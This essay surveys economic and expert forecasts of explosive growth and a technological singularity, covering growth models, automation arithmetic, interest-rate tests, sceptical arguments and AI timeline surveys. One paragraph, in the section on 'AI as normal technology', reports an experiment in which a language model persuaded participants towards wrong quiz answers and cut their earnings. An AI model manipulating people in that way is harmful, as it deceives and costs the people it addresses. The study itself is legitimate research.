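Economists who take explosive growth seriously usually base their arguments on the work machines can do, not on statistical trends. In an influential 2017 version of this argument, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automating all production makes the growth rate rise for ever, as in the last stage of Nordhaus's model. Output would become infinite at a particular date only if machines also automated research and discoveries kept coming easily enough.

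Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving defined explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than three years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI, identified three things that could speed growth up about tenfold. A workforce made of software can expand along with the economy, which restores the increasing returns that population growth once provided. Companies can also add to such a workforce much faster than people can raise children. And a rapid wave of automation would raise output sharply while it lasted. They weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought none decisively ruled out explosive growth, but they didn't think high confidence in it was warranted.

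In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu argued that such accelerations are close to a historical norm, citing the transitions to farming and industry. He added that poor countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with rich ones. Their growth shows that an economy can build factories and train workers at that speed, but they were copying existing technology, and an economy at the frontier would have to invent its own. Clancy cautioned that every model simplifies, and that a simplification that is harmless in the setting it was built for may matter a great deal in a very different world.

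### The slowest tasks

Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain only as strong as its weakest link. Production needs many different tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. If machines do some tasks almost without limit, the tasks people still do will determine how fast the economy grows.

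A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people do every task at first, all tasks are equally important, and σ now measures how easily one task substitutes for another. Machines then take over a fraction f of the tasks, do them in unlimited quantity at no cost, and the displaced workers spread themselves over the rest. If σ is less than one, output per worker rises from 1 to

1/(1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

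| Tasks that machines do | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ is near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

Free and unlimited machine labour in 30% of all tasks would only double output, but automating the last few tasks would add more than automating all the others combined. Output has a ceiling unless machines can eventually do every task.

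The formula also shows how automation could continue for generations without speeding up growth. With a σ of 0.5, machines that take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year produce steady growth of 2% a year, about the rate at which American income per person has grown for 150 years. Growth of 30% would require them to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year. So economists and people who expect an explosion disagree largely about how fast machines will take over tasks.

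Epoch AI found that growth in its economic model, GATE, may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it has automated 50 to 70%. The group was surprised that the effect came so early. The table suggests that this growth might not last. If automating 30% of tasks roughly doubles output, that is enough for about four years of growth at 20%. To sustain that rate, the economy has to automate the harder tasks just as quickly, or improve its technology in some other way.

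Jones expects weak links to delay AI's effects but not prevent them. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all of these links, but that this would take decades. Anthropic approached him about a job after he finished the article, and he has been on its payroll since the end of June 2026.

Some tasks might stay with people because customers want a person to do them. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational" for goods whose value depends partly on a person being involved. In an interview with Patel, *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he argued that these goods would stay scarce when automation made much else abundant, because the supply of people is limited. If spending moved towards live performances and human teachers, the economy would have an extreme form of Baumol's disease.

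### Will growth reach double digits?

Growth forecasts for the next decade or so differ widely. *AI's phony war?*, published in April 2026, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect American growth of less than 2% a year for the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) estimates the gain at 0.8 to 1.3 points, by analogy with earlier technological revolutions. People who work in AI often give much higher figures. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of these and compares them with its own baseline of 4 to 5%.

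| Source of the figure | Growth a year | Size of the economy after 15 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, Federal Reserve | Under 2% | Under 1.35 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | 4–8 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | 30% | 51 |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 100% at some point in the 2030s | 33,000, if it lasted |

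Moll and Imas advise people to decide how much richer they expect to be in fifteen years before working out the growth rate, because of the figures in the last column. Few people would volunteer a forecast that the economy will be fifty times larger in 2041, but 30% a year, which implies the same growth, can sound like an ordinary optimistic forecast.

Imas and co-author Ben Moll, both economists, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model will produce an economic explosion with numbers that look innocent. They argue that an actual explosion would require five things at once: automation must spread quickly through the whole economy; people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce; there must be buyers for the output and firms willing to invest; AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value; and automated research must make technology itself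 explode. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and take no position on 2080 or 2100.

Their list is probably too demanding. In the calculation above, machines that take over half of all tasks within fifteen years would quadruple output, which is growth of nearly 10% a year without an explosion in technology. But half of all tasks is a huge amount to automate in fifteen years, especially when it includes building, nursing and cooking, so the calculation supports their conclusion more than it weakens it.

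Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a weak test of their argument, because they would still win if growth reached 12%, which would contradict it. The American economy last grew by 15% in a year during the Second World War.

Quiggin saw the article when the economist Bradford DeLong reposted it, and realised that he had sketched the relevant analysis in his old review. He reprinted the review on 19 October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). In the subtitle, he jokes about receding forecasts by putting superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". His 2005 conclusion was more open than the new title. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he didn't rule out information technology spreading through large sectors and producing unprecedented growth, and he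 thought even a small chance of this was worth planning for.

A temporary burst of fast growth is easier to imagine than a permanent one. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth until everyone had one, and then the effect faded. The dynamo and the microscope kept growth higher for longer, the dynamo because it led to further inventions in many industries and the microscope because it helped people make discoveries. AI would do much for growth after most firms have adopted it only if it resembles the dynamo or the microscope.

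GDP might also not reflect a singularity in Vinge's sense. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that growth is a poor guide to which of two possible futures is more prosperous. He thinks that someone who learned how much GDP had grown by 2046 in each future should often hope for the one with slower growth. Minds far beyond the human level could therefore exist while GDP growth looks ordinary.

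### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might show up in prices. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have even less. Either belief should push rates up. For growth, the standard formula is

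r = δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, δ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 1% and γ is one, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

Long-term rates are far below that. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% in early 2023 and about 2.5% in 2025. Government borrowing may explain much of the rise. If faster growth explained all of it, the formula would imply an extra percentage point of growth a year.

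The three economists concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI within about thirty years, but the test detects confident expectations much better than modest ones. If growth is 2% for twenty years and might then jump to 30% for ten, the same values for δ and γ imply that a thirty-year bond should yield 3% when investors are sure there will be no jump and about 12% when they are sure there will be one. If they give the jump a 10% chance, the yield is only about 3.3%, because the bond's price depends mostly on the scenarios in which its payment is still valuable to them. At even odds, the yield is about 5%. Current yields are therefore hard to reconcile with investors thinking explosive growth is likely by the 2040s, but are consistent with them giving it a one-in-ten chance.

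Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if investors were becoming more confident of explosive growth. Investors may instead have expected slower growth, or thought that extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Workers who fear for their jobs may also save more, which would lower interest rates even if they were right to expect AI to transform the economy.

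## Forecasts of a late singularity, or of none

Nordhaus's data suggested an economic singularity no earlier than about 2100. Other writers expect a late singularity, or none, for reasons largely unrelated to economic statistics. Some think the acceleration has already peaked. Others accept that machines may surpass people but doubt that runaway progress would follow, or expect the change to take many decades.

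### Two curves with the same beginning

Theodore Modis believes that exponential growth is always the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which growth depends on both the size reached and the room left:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

M is the ceiling and α is the growth rate at the start. The solution is

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date when X reaches half of M. Long before t₀, this is almost the same as the exponential Me^(α(t − t₀)). When X has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, tabulates this gap for values of p from 10% to 50%.

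| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Modis thinks most people would accept a 15% gap between an exponential and an S-curve as clear. In practice the curves are harder to tell apart, because a forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate makes the early part of the gap hard to see. Modis found that an exponential fitted total American oil production about as well as an S-curve did until 1951, when the total had reached about 20% of its eventual ceiling.

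Early data can't show where an S-curve will level off. One fitted to world population between 1900 and 2009 levels off below ten billion. Modis also fitted another to population over the past two thousand years, and it levels off at 1.75 trillion people in about 2700.

He tries to get around this with a rule of thumb that a process can't have a serious impact on society until it has reached at least a tenth of its ceiling. Anything already changing the world would therefore have at most about a tenfold increase left. But the rule comes from processes whose ceilings people already know or think they know, and it failed for computer chips. Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold from its level in about 2012. The Intel chip he was waiting for that year had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion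 on two joined pieces of silicon, about 67 times as many.

### A peak that moved

Modis fitted a logistic curve to his 28 milestones since the Big Bang, using its bell-shaped rate of growth, and found that change had peaked in the mid-1990s. On this fit, the next milestones would come in 2033, 2078 and 2146. An exponential curve fitted the past almost as well, but the milestones it predicted did not appear.

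Modis's 2025 list dates AI to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic curve had predicted. The peak has moved with it and now falls between the Internet and AI. He expects the next milestone in 2050–2052, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

| Gaps before AI, going back | Years | Predicted gaps after AI | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
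| Internet to AI | 28 | AI to the next milestone | 29 |
| Nuclear energy to Internet | 44 | The one after | 40 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy | 55 | The one after that | 71 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 127 | Fourth | 147 |
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 311 | Fifth | 324 |

The future gaps roughly mirror the past ones because a logistic curve is symmetrical. Modis chose the curve, so the slowdown is as much an assumption as a result. In 2012, he used the same symmetry to estimate that the universe would end in about 15 billion years. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that his milestones could equally be the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity. In his latest paper, Modis describes the method as a heuristic and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue.

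The choice between the curves depends on whether innovation has a ceiling. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, argues that intelligence and innovation don't run out the way finite resources do. That is a reason to doubt any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that innovation will keep accelerating.

### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, thought that innovation had peaked much earlier. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner 2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, and divided each year's count by world population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873. In 2024 it falls below the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages, three events a year per billion people. He also added up all the events the curve predicts, past and future,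 to get an "economic limit" of technology. By his estimate, people had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

The table applies his formula to rounded population figures.

| Year | Population, billions | Events per billion people | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

Even on Huebner's curve, the world produces about as many innovations in 2024 as in 1873, but has six times as many people. This decline in innovations per person is hard to interpret because his source is a history book, which has room for only so many events. As the population grows, the number of listed events per person will fall however much people invent.

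Reason (2005) calls the list subjective. Huebner admitted this and used American patents per head as a check. The patent rate peaked in 1916 and then declined, but had begun to recover by the 1990s. It has since passed the old peak, reaching about 510 patents per million Americans in 2019, while the rate on his chart is always below 400. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. The futurist John Smart objected, in a press article reposted as *entering dark age of innovation nope* (2005), that Huebner missed the innovation that computers do "under the hood", for example in the design of a modern car.

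The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* offers some support for Huebner. His figures correlate strongly (0.865) with an index from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray also worked from reference books, so the two may share a bias.

Huebner suggested that people might be reaching the limits of the human brain instead of the limits of technology, and he listed AI among the inventions that could speed innovation up again.

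### More researchers for the same progress

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found better evidence that innovation is getting harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971, doubling every two years. By 2014, sustaining that growth took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, with effort measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Each researcher was therefore contributing an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a fall of about 7% a year. Webster (2017) explains that this result is puzzling because more researchers should make productivity grow faster.

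There were about 22 doublings in that period, so each one took about 14% more effort than the last. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the one before. If the first had taken two years, the tenth would have taken more than six. This is a strong argument for a slowdown as long as people do the research.

The same figures point to runaway progress if machines do the research. Suppose doubling the number of transistors also doubles the number of artificial researchers. The next doubling then takes 14% more work than the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes only 57% as long. In practice, chipmakers also have to build factories and run experiments, and transistors can't shrink for ever. But falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out Good's intelligence explosion.

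### Vinge's failed dreams

In February 2007, Vernor Vinge gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" to the Long Now Foundation. He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but he described a scenario in which software proves too complex to manage. Owners abandon failed projects, customers lose interest in faster hardware, and chipmakers slow down before they reach any physical limit. People later call the early twenty-first century the "Age of Failed Dreams".

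Vinge described three futures that might follow. In "A Return to MADness", countries again threaten one another with nuclear destruction. In "The Golden Age", people stay at peace and slowly become more prosperous over thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down and people rebuild it. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as insurance.

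He gave no odds for these futures, but he described weak demand for better hardware as a sign that the singularity was failing to arrive. Since 2023, however, AI companies have often wanted more chips than manufacturers could supply.

### Walsh's six arguments

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that machines could surpass people without setting off runaway growth in machine intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined Walsh's six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018) and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely.

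Walsh uses his "fast-thinking dog" to argue, as Vinge did with a similar example, that speed isn't intelligence. The distinction matters less once a machine can do what a scientist does. At a thousand times human speed, it could do the thinking of a forty-year career in about two weeks, although its experiments would take as long as anyone else's.

Walsh also objects that the human level isn't special, so passing it needn't trigger a singularity. But people design AI, and a machine at their level could help. Walsh replies that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to do it. A program that gets better at translation doesn't get better at machine learning.

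That distinction has become less clear. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini language models to write and test programs. One of these programs cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a case of AI helping to improve itself, though a 1% reduction is far from runaway self-improvement.

He also argues that improvements may shrink with each generation, and that physics may limit intelligence as it limits speed. Even if both are true, machines could still become far more intelligent than people, because nobody has shown that the human brain is close to a limit.

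His last argument comes from the theory of computation. For some problems, the work doubles with each item added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. No exponential improvement in hardware would make such problems easy. However, people rarely need a method that works for every case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

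Walsh shows that runaway growth in machine intelligence isn't inevitable, but none of his six arguments includes a date or a probability. He still expects machines to match human intelligence eventually, and named his 2018 book *2062* after the year suggested by a survey of experts.

### AI as normal technology

The most influential recent version of the sceptical view is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and getting those products adopted each have their own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, for example, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too.

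They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a machine much power, because people already extend their abilities with tools and because some tasks involve too much chance for anyone to do them much better than people do now. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues soon cast doubt on the prediction about persuasion. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to influence them. A language model was better than paid human persuaders at steering participants towards wrong answers, which reduced their earnings. The human persuaders had no special training, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the prediction is wrong.

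In a guide to their essay that September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since electricity was a normal technology in their sense. In November they published a joint statement with the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the Internet, and that a sufficiently strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. In February 2026, a study of AI agents that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Unreliable agents slow the adoption of AI by businesses, but the finding is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI could improve inside a laboratory.

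### Slower computing, or a different kind of AI

Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027, because companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing at the recent rate. Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train the largest models grew four- or fivefold a year up to 2024. Most of this growth came from larger budgets, since the computing power a dollar buys grew by only about 40% a year.

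If budgets stopped growing, a tenfold increase in computing would take about seven years instead of a year and a half. Better algorithms would offset part of this slowdown. If they made each unit of computing three times as effective every year, and abilities rose by a fixed amount each time effective computing doubled, progress would continue at a little more than half its old pace. It could slow further if researchers need growing amounts of computing to find better algorithms, or speed up again if AI finds them.

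Ord also thinks the newer training methods use computing inefficiently. In an October 2025 essay, he estimated that a model improves as much from 100 times more computing on each answer as from 10,000 times more computing on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need a "world model", learned from video and other sensory data, that lets them predict the results of their actions. He also argues that errors accumulate because a language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece had a 1% chance of being wrong and nothing corrected the errors, a model would complete a thousand-piece answer without error only about once in 23,000 attempts.

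The calculation leaves out models' ability to find and correct many of their own mistakes. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing long proofs in ordinary language. In 2022, LeCun claimed that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when the table does. That claim proved wrong even sooner, but his broader claim about robots and the physical world could still be right.

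### Can machines add to knowledge?

In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, Leroux and Larivée (2025) argue that the singularity is not a scientific idea, using standards from three thinkers. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn held that science repeatedly replaces its basic framework, so Leroux and Larivée reject a future in which machines answer every question within one final framework. Karl Popper required that evidence be able to refute a theory, but the singularity has so many forms and dates that its supporters can always turn to another when one fails. The sociologist Robert Merton wanted scientists to be disinterested, but many promoters of the singularity have something to sell.

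The objection based on Popper is valid against the general idea of a singularity, but not against a forecast with a date and a criterion. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021 has failed, and Vinge's will fail if the singularity hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. A singularity also doesn't require machines to answer every question, and a commercial motive doesn't make a forecast false. Leroux and Larivée also wrongly write that Kurzweil moved his date for the singularity from 2045 to 2030. The newspaper article they cite is about immortality, and he has kept 2045 for the singularity.

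Their strongest claim is that AI only processes what people already know and can't make scientific progress by itself. Results from 2025 and 2026 contradict the first part. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. In January 2026, AI systems solved one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős with little human help, although mathematicians then found similar results in earlier work. People still chose the problems and decided what counted as success, so these cases don't show that AI can run a research programme alone.

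### Denial and delay

These writers disagree about different parts of the singularity.

| Writer | What they expect | Deny or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Change slows from about now | Deny |
| Huebner | Technology approaches a limit | Deny, unless AI or better brains reverse the decline |
| Leroux and Larivée | Machines stay dependent on human knowledge | Deny |
| Walsh | Machines match people, perhaps in about 2062 | Doubts the runaway only |
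| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades of gradual change under human control | Deny a sudden break in the foreseeable future |
| Ord | Progress slows as spending growth slows | Delay |
| LeCun | Human-level AI needs new methods | Delay |

The singularity could be delayed and still arrive before 2060. If progress fell to half its recent pace in 2027, an event that would otherwise have come in 2035 would come in 2043. LeCun's view also allows for a singularity before 2060, since he has said that human-level AI could take about a decade if his approach works, and longer if it doesn't.

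## Surveys, prediction platforms and the record of past predictions

Toby Walsh got his date of 2062 by asking experts rather than from a model. Researchers have collected such guesses since the 1970s by questioning people and gathering published forecasts. Nearly all of the guesses are about when machines will match people, not when the singularity will arrive, but there are enough of them to check how well people forecast AI and which mistakes they share.

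Some of the best-known forecasts were much too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Three years later *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. AI Impacts lists a similar forecast from 2007 by the entrepreneur Peter Voss, who expected human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five.

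### Convenient dates

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers. She found that the predicted years matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, forecasters predict that a technology that might save them from death will arrive just within their own lifetimes. A rival joke is that AI is always about twenty years away, near enough to attract attention and far enough that nobody will check the prediction.

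Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested both ideas on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance. If a forecaster dated only superintelligence, or only a partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

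These rules can affect the result. The midpoint rule reduces Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 to 2017, a year he never singled out. That is 24 years after he wrote, so his wide range would count as one more prediction that AI was about twenty years away.

In the strict version of the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive right at the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala found evidence against this. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave dates within five years of it. The result doesn't rule out a looser version, in which people merely favour dates they can expect to live to see.

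The predictions fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away better. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong wrote in *AI timeline predictions* that the usual stereotype of 20 to 30 years didn't quite fit, but 15 to 25 years did. Choosing the range after seeing the data exaggerates the clustering, so this is fairly weak evidence that forecasters share a habit of placing AI about twenty years ahead.

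Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of time horizons to the rest. But only predictions with short enough time horizons could have failed by 2012. A 1970 forecast of AI in sixty years, for example, would still be open today.

### A misread column

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, discovered that this was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and had counted every prediction marked "expert authority" as an expert's. That label meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. Kurzweil,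 Moravec, Good and Schmidhuber each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' field.

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
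| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The joke about twenty years fits AGI researchers and futurists much better than AI researchers in general. This difference doesn't show which group was more accurate, since most of their predicted dates had not yet passed.

There are still good reasons to doubt that expertise helps much. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody has yet built a human-level machine, so AI forecasters get almost no such practice. Armstrong and Sotala also note that people can schedule work reasonably well when it mainly needs time and money. Work that needs new ideas is harder to schedule, and mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasts based on hardware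 treat AI as work that mainly needs time and money.

### Were past forecasters too optimistic?

AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) finds that, apart from a handful of very early predictions, forecasts look fairly similar over time. It therefore disputes the common view that AI researchers have always been wildly optimistic. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed 67 researchers in AI and computer science, and most of them correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but writers still quote the bolder predictions of Simon and Minsky. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered Michie's whole survey as one prediction, which gave its mostly cautious respondents no more weight together than a single optimistic forecaster.

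This means most researchers did not make Simon's mistake, but that is little to their credit if they expected about the same wait in every decade.

### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey includes people who would never publish a prediction, but the answers still depend on whom the organisers ask. AI Impacts lists one survey in which 26 technologists expected human-level AI in 2085.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, including the hundred most cited AI researchers, and about 170 people replied. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the 29 respondents from the most-cited group, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

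AI Impacts has run the largest series of such surveys since 2016. It asks respondents when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents give a probability for each of several fixed years, while others give a year for each of several fixed probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

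AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. The table also includes answers to a related question about when machines could fully take over every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Years ahead | Even odds that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2138 |
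| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The most recent HLMI date is 18 years ahead, which falls inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster. But if HLMI were always predicted to be twenty years away, the predicted date would keep moving later, and it has instead come 19 years closer in eight years.

All three revisions of the HLMI date moved it earlier. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so this pattern hints that researchers had been reacting too slowly. But three revisions are few, and the surveys did not follow the same people. The largest revision, of twelve years, came in 2023, when AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is probably a better explanation for that revision than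 the change in who was invited.

The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The results were more than eighteen months old when they appeared.

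A low response rate matters most if the people who reply hold unusual views. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. Its *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, reports that only about 10% of respondents in 2023 had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. So enthusiasts probably don't dominate the results, but most of the answers come from people who haven't specially studied the question. Grace recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

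### Every task or every occupation

The most puzzling result, in the last column of the table, is that the 2024 forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation were 56 years apart. The two dates ought to be nearly the same, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation.

AI Impacts randomly assigns people to one of the two questions, so the difference can't come from one group being more optimistic. Before answering, those asked about occupations consider particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon's day may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large.

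AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the headline date is biased because it leaves out the later answers. Nobody has shown that the HLMI question is the better one, so a newspaper could report 2098 (in the long range) with as much justification as 2042 (in the middle range). Changing the question's wording therefore has a bigger effect on the forecast date than eight years of progress in AI.

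### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, repeatedly surveys the same panel about AI. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

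The institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. Because of that assumption, these are not the dates by which forecasters gave AGI even odds.

Assuming that the panel will recognise AGI this century, the median expert gives a 50% chance of it by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by the 80% chance that the assumption holds gives overall chances of 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% about halfway between the two dates, in 2057 or 2058.

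Individual forecasts vary widely around these medians. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a question the institute asked in 2025 about whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

On the website Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and update it at any time. At the end of 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that the first general AI system would arrive by about 2031, while AI researchers in the fourth survey gave 2042. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters had expected it to take several decades.

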